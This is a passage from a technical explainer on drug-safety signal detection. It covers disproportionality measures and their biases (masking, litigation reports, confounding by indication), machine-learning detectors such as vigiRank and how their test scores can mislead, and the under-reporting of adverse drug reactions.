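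All of the rules produce many false alerts by chance. When a drug and an event have no association, a 95% interval will still lie entirely above "no association" about 2.5% of the time. Across 100,000 such pairs with enough reports for the interval to be accurate, that is about 2,500 false alerts. Fusaroli and colleagues note that shrinkage reduces these errors without formally controlling their overall rate, and that intervals of this kind account only for random variation, so they don't protect against bias in the reports.

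### Masking

Drug A's score can fall sharply without any change in drug A's reports. Suppose the database gains a drug B with 10,000 reports, 8,000 of them for the same event. The row for all other drugs now has 8,400 reports of the event among 408,000, or about 2.1%. Drug A's share is still 1%, so its PRR drops from 9.95 to 0.49. Its expected count rises from 2.1 to about 41 and its IC falls to −1.0, so a pair that had passed every threshold by a wide margin now appears to be reported less often than expected.

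Maignen, Hauben and Dogné (2017), in *A mathematical framework to quantify the masking effect*, measure the damage with a masking ratio, the factor by which drug A's score would rise if an analyst deleted drug B. For the PRR it is

(1 + B's reports of the event / other drugs' reports of the event) / (1 + B's reports / other drugs' reports)

where "other drugs" excludes both A and B. Here that is (1 + 8,000 / 400) / (1 + 10,000 / 398,000), or about 20.5, and multiplying 0.49 by 20.5 gives back the original score, apart from rounding. Using a lower confidence bound in place of the ratio does not help. In their analysis, the same product causes the most masking either way, and to a similar extent.

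In VigiBase, masking hid for years a possible link between the antidepressant venlafaxine and rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue. Statins, the cholesterol drugs, are a well-known cause of rhabdomyolysis and account for 43% of all reports of it. Fusaroli and colleagues found that in 2003 there were 15 reports of rhabdomyolysis with venlafaxine against 23 expected, and the pair did not stand out until 2010. When they deleted the reports of rhabdomyolysis with statins, the 2003 figures became 14 reports against 6 expected, enough for an alert seven years earlier. An alert would have given reviewers a reason to read the reports, though it would not have proved that venlafaxine causes the condition.

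How common masking is depends on how large an effect counts as a problem. Maignen, Hauben and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Extent and Impact of the Masking Effect of Disproportionality Analyses*, examined almost 50,000 drug-event pairs in EudraVigilance and in the drug company Pfizer's own database. Another product lowered the score to some degree for about 60% of pairs in EudraVigilance and 84% in Pfizer's data, but masking that the team classed as important affected only 0.003% of pairs. Yet deleting the worst masking product for each event revealed 974 new alerts in EudraVigilance, some of them true. Since 0.003% of 50,000 is one or two pairs, most of the 974 were presumably just short of the threshold.

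The low average is less reassuring than it looks because the important cases in EudraVigilance mostly involved events that people rarely report. When an event has few reports, one drug can easily account for most of them. Maignen and colleagues add that these rarely reported events often matter for public health.

For some events, masking is severe across the whole database. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* studied FAERS reports of dying bone tissue, using as negative controls 34 drugs that should show no association with it. The controls' median ROR should have been about 1 but was 0.16, so a drug would have needed an ROR about six times the controls' median just to reach 1. Deleting every report that named a bone-strengthening drug or one of the antiretrovirals involved in lawsuits removed 58% of the cases and raised the median to 0.38. Deleting the reports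 on steroids as well raised it to 0.44. By then the researchers had discarded 571,815 reports, and 88% of the controls were still below 1.

Correction therefore works well when one drug causes the masking and only partly when many do. An analyst usually knows which products to remove, since the 2014 study found that the worst masking products were ones known to cause the reaction. In reports about children, vaccines are an obvious candidate. *Masking by vaccines in pediatric drug safety signal detection* (2018) found that deleting vaccine reports changed other products' RORs by an amount that depended on the event, and advised doing so for events that people typically report after vaccination. According to Maignen and colleagues, nobody had shown by 2017 that routine unmasking finds enough additional harms, or finds them early enough, to justify the extra false alerts.

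### Publicity and lawsuits

Publicity can raise an alert where there is no harm, because it affects the reporting of one drug with one event and so does not cancel out of the ratio. Up to 1998, VigiBase held one report of autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, against 0.03 expected. The raw ratio was about 33, but shrinkage kept the pair below the threshold. A fraudulent paper, since retracted, then claimed that the vaccine was linked to autism. Fusaroli and colleagues count 42 reports in 1999 against 0.4 expected, which gives an IC of about 5.6. Shrinkage reduces the raw ratio from 105 to about 47, which is still far above the threshold. Reports of autism with other vaccines also rose, although none of them causes it.

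Lawsuits can distort the statistics even more visibly. VigiBase contains 886 reports of anhedonia, the loss of the ability to feel pleasure, with the cancer drug docetaxel, against 101 expected. Most arrived in 2018 and 2019, and 95% of them listed the same seven complaints, including hair loss, discomfort and emotional distress. That combination occurs only six other times in the database. The reports probably came from a single court case, so hundreds of them were not the independent observations that the statistics assume. When the researchers removed every report with all seven complaints, 67 remained, fewer than the 97 expected.

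*Screening for adverse reactions in EudraVigilance* (Candore, 2016) reports that EMA leaves litigation reports out of its ROR calculations but lets reviewers read them when they evaluate a signal. This is a sensible compromise, because a person who is suing may well have been harmed. Reports prompted by news stories are harder to exclude because nothing marks them as such. An analyst can compare sudden jumps in a score with the dates of news stories and official warnings, but a real new hazard, such as a contaminated batch, can produce the same jump.

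### The illness, the patient and the subgroup

A drug can be reported with an event more often than expected because the illness it treats causes the event. This is called confounding by indication, where the indication is the illness a doctor prescribes the drug for. For example, VigiBase has 167 reports of ischaemic stroke with insulin, against 114 expected. Diabetes raises the risk of stroke, so the pair would stand out even if insulin had no effect on that risk. When Fusaroli and colleagues compared insulin only with other diabetes drugs, they found 81 reports against 166 expected.

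Sometimes a report lists the illness being treated as an adverse reaction to the drug. Lanadelumab is used only to treat hereditary angioedema, yet VigiBase holds 1,707 reports of hereditary angioedema as an adverse event of lanadelumab, against 0.6 expected. A program that only counts reports will put this pair near the top of its list, even though a human reader would see at once that a drug cannot have caused a hereditary disease. The reports might still be useful if some of those patients had got worse on the drug.

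Confounding can also keep a pair from raising an alert. Finasteride, which mostly men take, had 59 reports of breast cancer against 47 expected, too small an excess to raise one. Most reports of breast cancer concern women, so the comparison set the expected count far too high for men. Among men, there were 47 reports against 1 expected. The drug's product information now lists male breast cancer, though studies of patient registries have produced conflicting results on whether finasteride causes it.

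The standard remedy is to calculate the ratio separately within groups of similar patients. *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice*, which summarises a large European research project called PROTECT, reports that this works better than stratification, in which analysts combine the groups into one adjusted figure. This may be because a combined figure dilutes an effect that exists in only one group. The antibiotic ceftriaxone, for example, had fewer reports of hepatitis than expected overall (297 against 350), but more than expected among people over 85 (31 against 13).

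Restricting the analysis to a subgroup can introduce new errors. Fusaroli and colleagues examined anaemia with tisagenlecleucel, a cell therapy for leukaemia, and found 70 reports against 23 expected. Leukaemia itself causes anaemia, so the natural check is to look only at leukaemia patients. In that group the excess disappeared, with 33 reports against 36 expected. But a third of the comparison reports in the group involved three other leukaemia drugs linked to anaemia, so the check for confounding had made masking worse. An analyst cannot determine from the numbers alone which of the two results to believe.

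Restricting the analysis to serious reports can hide a well-established harm. Pembrolizumab, a cancer drug that can damage the heart, had 359 reports of cardiac failure in the full database, compared with 152 expected. Among serious reports, it had 261, compared with 291 expected. Cancer patients are frail, so reports about them tend to count as serious whatever the event. Cardiac failure also makes a report serious. Selecting on seriousness therefore distorts the apparent association between the drug and the event, an error statisticians call collider bias.

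### One harm under several codes

If eight reports are split evenly between two MedDRA terms, neither term reaches EMA's minimum of five. Tisagenlecleucel weakens the immune system, but VigiBase held only three reports for it under the term "respiratory tract infection", where two were expected. Adding related terms such as pneumonia and sinusitis gave 109 reports, with 83 expected, and counting all infections gave 659, with 304 expected.

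Coarser groups can hide an excess by mixing it with many unrelated complaints. Efalizumab, another drug that acts on the immune system, had no significant excess of nerve damage when Fusaroli and colleagues used a broad group of nerve disorders, with 23 reports against 16 expected. Two specific terms within that group did show a significant excess, with ten reports of demyelinating polyneuropathy, in which nerves lose their insulation, against two expected, and three of Guillain-Barré syndrome against 0.1 expected.

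The European Medicines Agency's guideline recommends routine screening of individual MedDRA terms at the dictionary's second most specific level, because no standard grouping has performed better overall. It allows analysts to merge terms that a doctor could not reliably tell apart in a single patient. *How to interact with medical terminologies?* reports that, in separate tests, grouping terms revealed more signals but did not necessarily reveal them earlier, possibly because the groups were too large.

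Differences in coding habits can also look like differences between drugs. *Analysis of interstitial lung disease in pharmacovigilance databases* found that the coding of this group of lung conditions varied substantially over time, between countries and between types of reporter. The paper suggests that AI might help to choose the terms, but warns that a model trained on past reports could learn the same inconsistencies.

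### How well the methods find known reactions

Researchers test these methods on reference sets, which mostly consist of reactions that already appear in product information. Candore plotted the average recall and precision of 15 alert rules, including versions of the PRR, ROR, IC and EBGM, across several databases. None combined high recall with high precision, and changing the thresholds made more difference than changing the statistic. With suitable thresholds, the ROR could approximate all of the others. He concluded that an organisation should choose its statistic mainly for ease of use.

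With a stricter minimum number of reports, the ROR behaves like the Bayesian methods, as it did with the three reports against 0.5 expected. *Safety assessment of laronidase*, like many papers of its kind, describes the PRR and ROR as sensitive and the Bayesian methods as specific, but that description depends on the usual thresholds.

In EudraVigilance, the ROR rule with a minimum of three reports had a recall of 40.6% and a precision of 11.0%. Raising the minimum to five lowered recall to 35.6% and raised precision to 15.3%. Raising the threshold for the ratio itself is a worse trade-off. Slattery, Alvarez and Hidalgo (2013), in *Choosing thresholds for statistical signal detection with the proportional reporting ratio*, tested a range of thresholds by how many known reactions each would catch and how much earlier an investigation could begin. Raising the required lower bound for the PRR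 cut false alerts but lost many real reactions, while requiring more reports cut false alerts and lost few of them. A plausible explanation is that many real reactions only modestly raise the risk of a common event, so their ratios stay close to 1 however many reports arrive.

Flagging every report of an event on a fixed list can be about as precise as using the statistics. EMA keeps a list of designated medical events, which are serious and often caused by medicines. Flagging every report of one of these events, with no calculation, had a precision of 15.4%, about the same as the ROR, but a recall of only 19.1%. Among pairs involving these events for which the ROR had raised no alert, about 14% were still known reactions. Flagging deaths had a precision of only 5.4%. When EMA combined the ROR with such clinical criteria and tested the result against its previous method, the number of pairs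 for review fell by 44%, from 134,396 to 74,707, and validated signals rose from three to seven. The fall in workload is clear, but there were too few signals to show that the new method finds more harms.

Candore and colleagues later found much lower recall for a similar rule. Of 37,154 reactions in the product information of centrally approved medicines, EMA's method flagged 11.2%, with a precision of 13.6%. Recall was low mainly because 81% of the listed reactions had never appeared in a spontaneous report to EudraVigilance, so no method that counts reports could find them. Of the 7,256 with at least one report, the method flagged 4,143, or 57%, according to the study's supplement. The 2016 and 2021 tests used different lists of reactions, and the gap between 40.6% and 11.2% shows how heavily recall depends on the list used.

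Reactions identified or confirmed after approval are a fairer test, because the system is meant to find those. For them, recall was 25.7% and precision was 4.2%, which means about 23 false alerts for every true one. Actual precision was probably somewhat higher, because the test counted any alert for a reaction missing from the list as false, even if the reaction was real but not yet confirmed.

The same study tested whether adding non-serious reports, which became compulsory in the EU in 2017, improved detection. The number of alerts rose by 5.5%. When the researchers replaced the new reports with shuffled versions that paired the same drugs and events at random, the number still rose by 4.4%. Most of the increase could therefore have come from volume alone, since a growing database will raise more alerts even if the added reports contain no information about which drug caused which event.

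Evidence is weaker on whether disproportionality analysis detects reactions earlier than other methods. According to the European guideline, it has done so for many reactions, though not for every type. But most reference sets do not record when regulators confirmed each reaction, and a test that uses all reports up to the present will include many that doctors sent because the reaction was already on the label. *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset* (Kefala, Painter and colleagues, 2026) adds those dates for EU medicines, so that a test can use only the reports made before confirmation.

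Counting also gives every report the same weight, whatever it contains. In 2009 the Uppsala Monitoring Centre identified photosensitivity, an abnormal reaction to sunlight, as a signal for the asthma drug montelukast, based on 16 reports from eight countries. Montelukast was the only suspected drug in 15 of them. In four patients the reaction cleared up after they stopped the drug, and in two of those it returned when they took it again. At the end of 2024, VigiBase held 31 reports of photosensitivity with montelukast, fewer than the 37 expected, and Fusaroli and colleagues found no excess in any subgroup they tested.

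## Machine-learning detectors and what their test scores show

A human reviewer of the montelukast reports could see details that a disproportionality score leaves out, such as how many countries the reports came from and whether patients recovered after stopping the drug. Machine-learning detectors can use such details. Their designers train them on many drug-event pairs that they already know to be real reactions or false alarms, and the software learns which features distinguish the two.

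### How a learned detector works

Most of these detectors use supervised learning. The designers build a table with one row for each drug-event pair and one column for each feature. A final column labels each pair 1 if it is a known reaction and 0 if they believe it is harmless. The software adjusts its weights to make its output fit those labels as closely as it can. It then gives each new pair a score, usually between 0 and 1. Reviewers can work down from the highest score or look only at pairs above a threshold.

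Some features come from the reports themselves, such as how complete they are, how recently they arrived and how many countries sent them. Time to onset is another possible feature, because an event that mostly begins within days of the first dose looks more suspicious than one spread evenly over years. Designers can also add outside information, such as whether a new drug's chemical structure resembles that of a drug known to damage the liver. A knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, may connect the drug to a protein it blocks, and that protein to heart rhythm. Such information could raise suspicion when there are still few reports. But it mostly extends what pharmacologists already know about similar drugs, so it should help least with harms nobody would have predicted.

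Reliable answers about which drugs cause which reactions are harder to obtain than features. Designers usually take the real reactions from product labels, but no authority publishes a list of events that a drug does not cause. They have to assume that a drug does not cause an event if there is no warning about it, so some of the drug-event pairs they class as harmless will be real reactions that nobody has confirmed yet.

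### vigiRank

Since 2014, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre has screened VigiBase with a learned detector called vigiRank. The centre says it ranks possible signals by several aspects of the strength of the evidence. *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance* (Caster, Sandberg and colleagues, 2017) lists five: whether the drug-reaction pair is reported disproportionately, how many of its reports are nearly complete, how many arrived in the last three years, how many include a written narrative, and how many countries have each received more reports than expected.

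vigiRank uses logistic regression, one of the simplest learned models. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a constant and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Caster and colleagues give an invented example with eight reports. Three are nearly complete, three are recent, three have narratives, four countries show an excess, and the pair is disproportionately reported. Together these features contribute 2.00. The constant is −3.45, so the total is −1.45 and the score is 1 / (1 + e^1.45), or about 0.19.

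The lowest possible score is 0.011 and the highest is 0.34. A pair with disproportionate reporting and nothing else in its favour scores 0.023. Disproportionality therefore only about doubles the odds implied by a pair's score, while the other four features together can multiply them by a further 22.

The centre tested vigiRank in its routine work. In May 2014, staff scored pairs of a new drug and an event from a list of critical terms, including only pairs with at most 30 reports, from at least two countries. They reviewed the pairs from the highest score down and sent promising ones to clinical experts, who decided whether to formally warn the members of the WHO programme. For comparison, Caster and colleagues used similar pairs from 2009 to 2013, when staff examined every pair whose IC lower bound had risen above 0 for the first time.

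| | IC rule, 2009–2013 | vigiRank, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial assessments | 1,592 | 194 |
| Sent to experts | 215 (14%) | 18 (9%) |
| Became signals | 19 (1.2%) | 6 (3.1%) |
| Initial assessments per signal | 84 | 32 |

With vigiRank, each assessment was about two and a half times as likely to lead to a signal. However, vigiRank's 3.1% rate is based on only six signals. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 7%, and with five signals the difference would not have been statistically significant. Staff also assessed only vigiRank's highest-scoring pairs but every pair that passed the IC rule, which Caster and colleagues accept could explain part of the gain.

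Staff and working methods had also changed between the two periods. Caster and colleagues reply that these changes would mainly affect which pairs went to the experts, whereas the improvement came in the experts' review. The experts turned a third of vigiRank's pairs into signals, compared with 9% of the earlier pairs. This defence is reasonable, but the team worked at the centre that had developed and adopted vigiRank, and the team itself called for independent verification.

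The results also show that a vigiRank score is not a probability in live use. None of the 194 pairs scored below 0.061, so if the scores were accurate probabilities, at least 12 pairs should have become signals. Only six did, perhaps partly because some reactions were already on the product label and could not count as new. This does not affect which pair to read first, but a score of 0.19 does not mean a 19% chance of harm.

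### A detector with an AUC of 0.97

Studies of machine-learning detectors usually report the area under the curve, or AUC. The curve plots recall against the share of harmless pairs that the detector wrongly flags as researchers lower the alert threshold from the highest score to the lowest. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen real reaction will score higher than a randomly chosen harmless pair. If a test has ten of each, there are 100 ways to match a real reaction with a harmless pair, and an AUC of 0.97 means that the real reaction scores higher in 97 of them. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

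*Machine Learning for Detection of Safety Signals From Spontaneous Reporting System Data* (Bae, Baek and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.97 for nivolumab, then a fairly new cancer drug, and 0.93 for docetaxel, an older one. The study used Korean case reports and gradient boosting. The software first builds a small decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the features. It then builds a second tree to correct the first one's errors, and so on. For nivolumab, it ran for 100 rounds and combined the trees, each at most four questions deep, into one probability.

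The 23 features included the four counts used in disproportionality analysis, the part of the body affected, and counts of reports by the patient's age and sex, by seriousness and by type of reporter. Bae and colleagues sorted the 136 events reported with nivolumab into three groups. Seventy were on the drug's label in Korea, the United States or Europe. Fifteen were not on the label of nivolumab or any similar drug, and experts thought them unlikely to be reactions. The team classed the remaining 51 as unknown and left them out of the test.

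On the same task, the ROR had an AUC of 0.55 for nivolumab and 0.51 for docetaxel, and the IC had 0.49 and 0.48. These scores are close to chance, even though regulators have found real signals with both measures for decades. One likely reason is that the team compared each drug only with a handful of other cancer drugs. If most of them cause nausea, nausea will not stand out for any of them. Bae and colleagues also cite an earlier study with the opposite result, in which the ROR and IC scored 0.67 and 0.69 and a machine-learning method called a random forest scored 0.52, though that study had not separated training data from test data.

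Two of the most influential features for nivolumab were the part of the body affected and the number of reports of the same event with the comparison drugs. Neither depends on reports about nivolumab. The model may therefore have partly learned which kinds of event tend to appear on cancer drugs' labels, which would give it a high score on this test without revealing much about nivolumab.

The test set was also tiny and partly synthetic. The team had only 15 harmless events against 70 real reactions, so it used a technique called SMOTE, which creates synthetic examples by blending similar original ones. If SMOTE made the two groups equal in size, as it usually does, 55 of the 70 harmless events were synthetic. The team then put a random quarter of all the examples into the test set, which would have contained about 17 harmless events, only about four of them original. Because the blending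 came before the split, a synthetic event in the test set could be a mixture of two events the model had seen in training. The standard precaution is to split first and create synthetic examples only for training. The ROR and IC did not benefit from this overlap, because the team scored them on the full set of known events.

### What the 2026 reviews found

*Comparative Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Methods*, a May 2026 review by Duru, Ezeja and colleagues, covers 12 studies that compared machine learning with disproportionality analysis on spontaneous reports. Machine learning performed better in nine. Its AUCs ranged from 0.52 to 1.0, against 0.46 to 0.69 for disproportionality analysis, and its recall ranged from 43% to 100%, against 18% to 75%. Among the best results the review lists is a gradient-boosting model with an AUC of 0.97 against 0.55. These are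 the same figures that Bae and colleagues reported for nivolumab, so their result still appears to be influential.

Duru and colleagues conclude that machine learning generally does better. That fairly summarizes the published results, but any flaws in the underlying tests also affect the review's conclusion. A detector can also achieve higher recall by flagging more pairs. Among the 148 unknown events for docetaxel, Bae and colleagues' detector flagged 93, the IC 28 and the ROR 14. The ranges do not show how much recall the older methods would have gained if their thresholds had been set to produce as many alerts.

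A second review, *Machine learning methods for predicting adverse drug events* (2026), covered 59 studies with 191 models, mostly relevant to patients outside hospital. Of the studies that reported an AUC, 85% had one above 0.70 on data from the same source as the training data. Only 11 of the 59 studies (18.6%) tested a model on data from a different source. About a third addressed the imbalance between rare cases with harm and common cases without it.

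Hospital research has the same weakness. *AI-Driven Approaches for Adverse Event Detection* (De Micco, Di Palma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies with AUCs as high as 0.98, but most used data from one hospital or a very specific setting. Most also reported only such scores and did not test whether the software reduced harm or changed what clinicians did. A more persuasive result than the AUCs came from a program that searched nearly 300,000 clinical notes and found 34 severe incidents that staff had never reported. Its precision was 28%, so reviewers had to check about 121 flagged items to find those incidents, which is worth the effort.

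### Known reactions and late reports

Many tests count a detector as successful if it finds reactions that are already on the product label. CIOMS advises using historical safety signals instead, because well-known reactions, many of them common complaints that trials had already revealed, have different reporting patterns. vigiRank's designers did this in an earlier test, using past signals from the European Medicines Agency.

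Testing on labelled reactions can distort scores in either direction. When Candore and colleagues restricted their test of EMA's rule to reactions identified or confirmed after approval, precision fell but recall rose. A score on either set of reactions is therefore a poor guide to the score on the other.

A second fault is to use reports that arrived after regulators had confirmed the harm. Suppose doctors have sent four reports of hepatitis with a drug by the time regulators add hepatitis to its label. The warning makes doctors look for hepatitis, and three years later there are 64 reports. A detector given all 64 will probably flag the pair, but there were only four when an alert would have been useful. Bae and colleagues mention as a strength that nivolumab's label stayed the same throughout their study. This implies that the reactions the model had to detect were already on the label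 when the reports came in.

Large language models can introduce the same error in another way. Even if researchers remove the later reports, a model's training text may include the product label or news stories about the warning. CIOMS points out that nobody can blind human experts to historical signals, so a test of experts working with software on old cases will also overstate how well they perform.

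### Dating the labels

To exclude late reports, a tester needs to know when each reaction was confirmed. Older reference sets record this poorly. SIDER, a public collection of about 140,000 drug-reaction pairs from product labels, has no dates, and its owners last updated it in 2015. Another widely used set has only 399 test cases, covering four conditions, including acute liver injury.

Kefala and colleagues built their dated European set from 17,763 versions of the product information for 1,513 medicines, published between 1995 and 2025. It contains 125,026 drug-event associations. Of the 110,823 associations for the 1,479 medicines still on the market, 74.5% were known before marketing and 25.5% (28,289) were added afterwards. If a test uses every reaction on these labels, about three quarters of its targets will be reactions that post-approval monitoring did not need to find.

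For each of the 28,289 later additions, a tester can look up the date the reaction was added to the label, remove all reports received after that date, and calculate the detector's features from the rest. Running the detector month by month on those remaining reports then shows whether it would have raised an alert before the label changed, and how long before. Half of the medicines had their first label update within about two years of approval, so the cut-off matters even for recently approved drugs.

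The fix is incomplete because the set uses the date of the formal label change. Regulators will have detected and discussed the signal up to several months earlier, and their suspicion may have prompted some of the reports from those months. Where the signal went to the EU's expert committee, the set also gives the meeting date, which a cautious tester could use as an earlier cut-off. The set lists only reactions that regulators accepted, so testers still have to find their own harmless pairs. It also excludes most medicines in the EU, because national authorities approved them.

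Language models also make errors when they extract data. Kefala and colleagues used DeepSeek V3 to extract the adverse events from each document. Two researchers checked its output for the latest version of every label and found it 95.1% accurate. Its most common mistake was missing an event, and the researchers added the missing events by hand.

They describe this check only for the latest versions, so a reaction missed in an older version could be given the wrong date. If the model missed hepatitis in a 2008 label but found it in the 2010 version, a reaction known from trials would look like one discovered in 2010. If, for illustration, this happened to 4% of the events in the medicines' first labels, about 3,400 reactions would be wrongly counted as later additions, roughly one in eight of that group. A test that relied on those dates would again include reports from after the harm was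 known.

Matching the extracted phrases to MedDRA was another source of error. The software found an identical MedDRA term for 73.5% of terms, and the language model chose the nearest one for another 22.2%. Kefala and colleagues warn that a successful match may still have the wrong meaning. A change of wording could also look like a new reaction, for example if a 2012 label says "liver problems" and a 2015 label says "hepatitis".

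### Overlap between training and test

CIOMS warns that training and test sets can overlap even when they share no examples, because both may cover the same limited group of drugs and events while the live database covers many more. Suppose the training set includes nausea with drug A and the test set includes nausea with drug B. A model that has learned that nausea is on almost every drug label will get the second pair right without any evidence about drug B.

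In Kefala and colleagues' data, only 21.7% of event terms were unique to one product, so a model could score well by taking a shortcut and guessing that each label lists the events common on other labels. It would then miss the unusual, drug-specific reactions that a monitor most needs to catch.

A random split does not prevent this. *Detecting early safety signals of infliximab using machine learning algorithms* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022) also divided the known adverse events of its drug, which acts on the immune system, at random between training and test. A stricter method is to keep whole drugs out of training, or whole classes of drugs, since similar drugs share many reactions. Keeping out whole categories of event shows whether the model can recognise a kind of harm that was absent from its training data. De Micco and colleagues recommend a similar method for hospitals, training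 on several and testing on one that contributed no training data.

### Enriched test sets

Testers often add extra reactions to their test sets because real ones are rare. Norén, Meldau and Ellenius (2025) point out in *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition* that this makes a detector look better than it is, because the balance between harmful and harmless cases becomes unrealistic and the added cases may be too easy.

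The nivolumab detector shows the effect of the balance. At the threshold Bae and colleagues chose, they gave its AUC as 0.964. When a detector only answers yes or no, its AUC is the average of its recall and specificity, so suppose that both were 96.4%. Among 100,000 pairs, it would produce these results:

| | Half the pairs are real reactions | One pair in 1,000 is a real reaction |
|---|---|---|
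| Real reactions | 50,000 | 100 |
| Real reactions flagged | 48,200 | 96 |
| Harmless pairs flagged | 1,800 | 3,596 |
| Precision | 96.4% | 2.6% |

In the second column, a reviewer would find one real reaction in every 38 alerts. The docetaxel detector had an AUC of 0.863 at its chosen threshold. On the same assumptions, its precision would be 86% in the balanced set but 0.6% in the live one, or one real reaction in about 160 alerts. A gap between the detectors that looks modest in the test therefore means reviewing about four times as many alerts for each real reaction in practice. This difference in workload can't be predicted from the AUC alone, because the AUC does not depend on prevalence.

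Live performance could be even worse, because the test left out the ambiguous "unknown" events. When Bae and colleagues ran the detectors on these events, the detectors flagged 31 of 51 for nivolumab and 93 of 148 for docetaxel. If they were as accurate here as in the test, about 100 of docetaxel's 148 unknown events would have to be real reactions missing from its label. Some may well be, since the unknown group includes reactions on the labels of similar drugs. Bae and colleagues also found published clinical reports supporting two events that only their model had flagged for nivolumab, inflammation of the gall bladder and of the small airways. But docetaxel is an old drug with a well-studied safety record, so it is more likely that the detector raises many more false alerts on difficult events than on easy ones.

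Easy cases inflate recall in a similar way. Suppose a team tests software that finds reports about pregnancy, and collects its test examples by searching for the word "pregnant". The search finds 80 of the 100 relevant reports in the database, and the software recognises 76 of them, an apparent recall of 95%. The other 20 reports mention only a scan at 12 weeks or a newborn's malformation, and the software recognises five. Its true recall is 81%, but the team can't tell this from its test set.

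CIOMS describes a simple way to get a realistic precision figure. Testers run the detector on a random sample of live data and have people judge everything it flags, as the Uppsala researchers did with their duplicate finder. Testers have to repeat this whenever the model changes. The method does not measure recall, because nobody examines the items the detector did not flag.

Norén and colleagues recommend setting a detector's targets according to how much harm each kind of error does. If missing a reaction does as much harm as 50 wasted reviews, for example, reviewers should look at any pair with more than a 1 in 51 chance of being real. This method requires scores that are accurate probabilities, and vigiRank's scores don't meet that requirement.

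They also propose that people review individual cases in a structured way alongside the statistics, and they apply their approach to finding pregnancy reports, detecting duplicates and removing patients' names with a language model. Reviewing cases can reveal differences between errors that a recall figure counts equally, as an example from CIOMS shows. If software fails to remove a full name that follows "Mr", users will rightly lose trust in it. If it leaves in the letters "AF", which could be someone's initials or short for atrial fibrillation, an expert might have done the same.

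### Evidence from live use

vigiRank appears to be the only learned detector with a published test in live signal detection. That test measured how many signals came out of each hour of reviewers' work, roughly speaking, and did not measure whether they came out earlier. Claims of earlier detection come from retrospective studies. In one that Duru and colleagues cite, gradient boosting found four of five adverse events in the first year while the traditional method found none. Five events are too few to estimate a detection rate, and only a live test can show what reviewers would have done with the alerts at the time.

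Plain counting has also been tested retrospectively. EMA's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) applied the PRR to old reports to see whether it would have raised an alert before regulators began to investigate. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *EudraVigilance Signal Detection Methods Help Detect Drug Safety Issues Earlier* (2010), it would have done so significantly earlier in about 54% of cases. A learned detector has to improve on that figure, since comparing it with no statistical screening would exaggerate its benefit.

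Health records, unlike spontaneous reports, include patients who took a drug without trouble. But *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* found surprisingly few public examples of routine screening of such data leading to regulatory action. Of more than 2,400 signals published between 1986 and 2019, only 2.9% rested on epidemiological data, and most of those used the data to assess a suspicion raised elsewhere. Three recent FDA studies that screened such data produced no new signals, although their alerts fitted the drugs' known safety profiles. In a British pilot, reviewers examined about 500 statistical alerts from general practice records and closed more than 400 at the validation stage.

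A convincing live test of a learned detector is feasible but slow. An organisation could randomly assign drug-event pairs to a learned ranking or a disproportionality ranking, hide from reviewers which method had picked each pair, and record the date of every signal. If the true yields were the 3.1% and 1.2% that Caster and colleagues reported, the organisation would need about 900 initial assessments per method for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At Uppsala's 2014 pace of 194 assessments per half-yearly round, the test would take nearly five years. EMA, whose staff reviewed 1,201 pairs in detail in 2025, could complete it in under two years.

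## Harms that are missed or found late

None of the detectors described so far can flag a reaction that nobody has reported, and most reactions never reach a database.

### How much goes unreported

The standard estimate of how many adverse drug reactions go unreported comes from *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006). The paper gathered 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for reactions among patients, and checked how many of those reactions had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported, and in the middle half of the studies the figure ranged from 82% to 98%.

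In general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 80% for the more serious reactions and 95% for all reactions. In hospitals, it was 95% even for serious reactions. Even conspicuous reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study that counted 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin die and peel away, over six years. Only 4% of them had been reported to the national monitoring programme.

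Reporting rates vary widely between drugs and between reactions, which a single average doesn't show. *Empirical estimation of under-reporting in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (2017) compared the number of known reactions in FAERS with the number expected from drug use and published rates. For statins, FAERS held between 0.01% and 44% of the expected cases, depending on the reaction. For some other drugs the figure was above 100%, so the expected numbers were sometimes too low, or some reports were duplicates or described events that the drug had not caused. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable, but the spread matters because disproportionality scores cancel out under-reporting only when it affects all of a drug's reactions equally. If doctors report 44% of the cases of one reaction and 0.01% of the cases of another, the second must harm 4,400 times as many people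 to produce the same number of reports.

Legal duties to report have not ended underreporting. Swiss law requires health professionals to report serious reactions, yet earlier studies found that only 3% to 12% of hospital admissions caused by drugs led to a report, according to Weber, Bartel and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations*.

### Why clinicians do not report

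In 1976 the British doctor William Inman listed the reasons for not reporting adverse drug reactions as "seven deadly sins", and researchers still use an expanded version of the list. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, applied it to 65 studies, most of them surveys. Ignorance of what to report, or how, came up in 86% of the studies, and lethargy, which includes lack of time and forgetting, in 85%.

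Those figures are shares of studies. Among the people who answered, an average of 38% gave reasons classed as ignorance and 33% gave reasons classed as lethargy. About 37% said they had no reporting form to hand, and 20% feared legal trouble. None of the studies described the people who did not respond, who may well also be the least likely to report reactions. Training increases reporting, but only temporarily.

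Some of these attitudes harm detection more than their frequency suggests. About 27% of respondents lacked the confidence to report a mere suspicion, and 29% believed that all marketed drugs are well tolerated or that their serious reactions are already well documented. A doctor who reports only when sure of the cause will report reactions that are already on the label and leave out the new ones that monitoring is meant to find.

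### Why a rise in a common illness is hard to see

Suppose that a million people take a drug for a year, that it causes heart attacks and a rare form of liver failure, and that the heart attacks do 50 times as much damage as the liver failure.

| | Rare liver failure | Heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cases expected without the drug | 1 | 10,000 |
| Extra cases that the drug causes | 100 | 5,000 |
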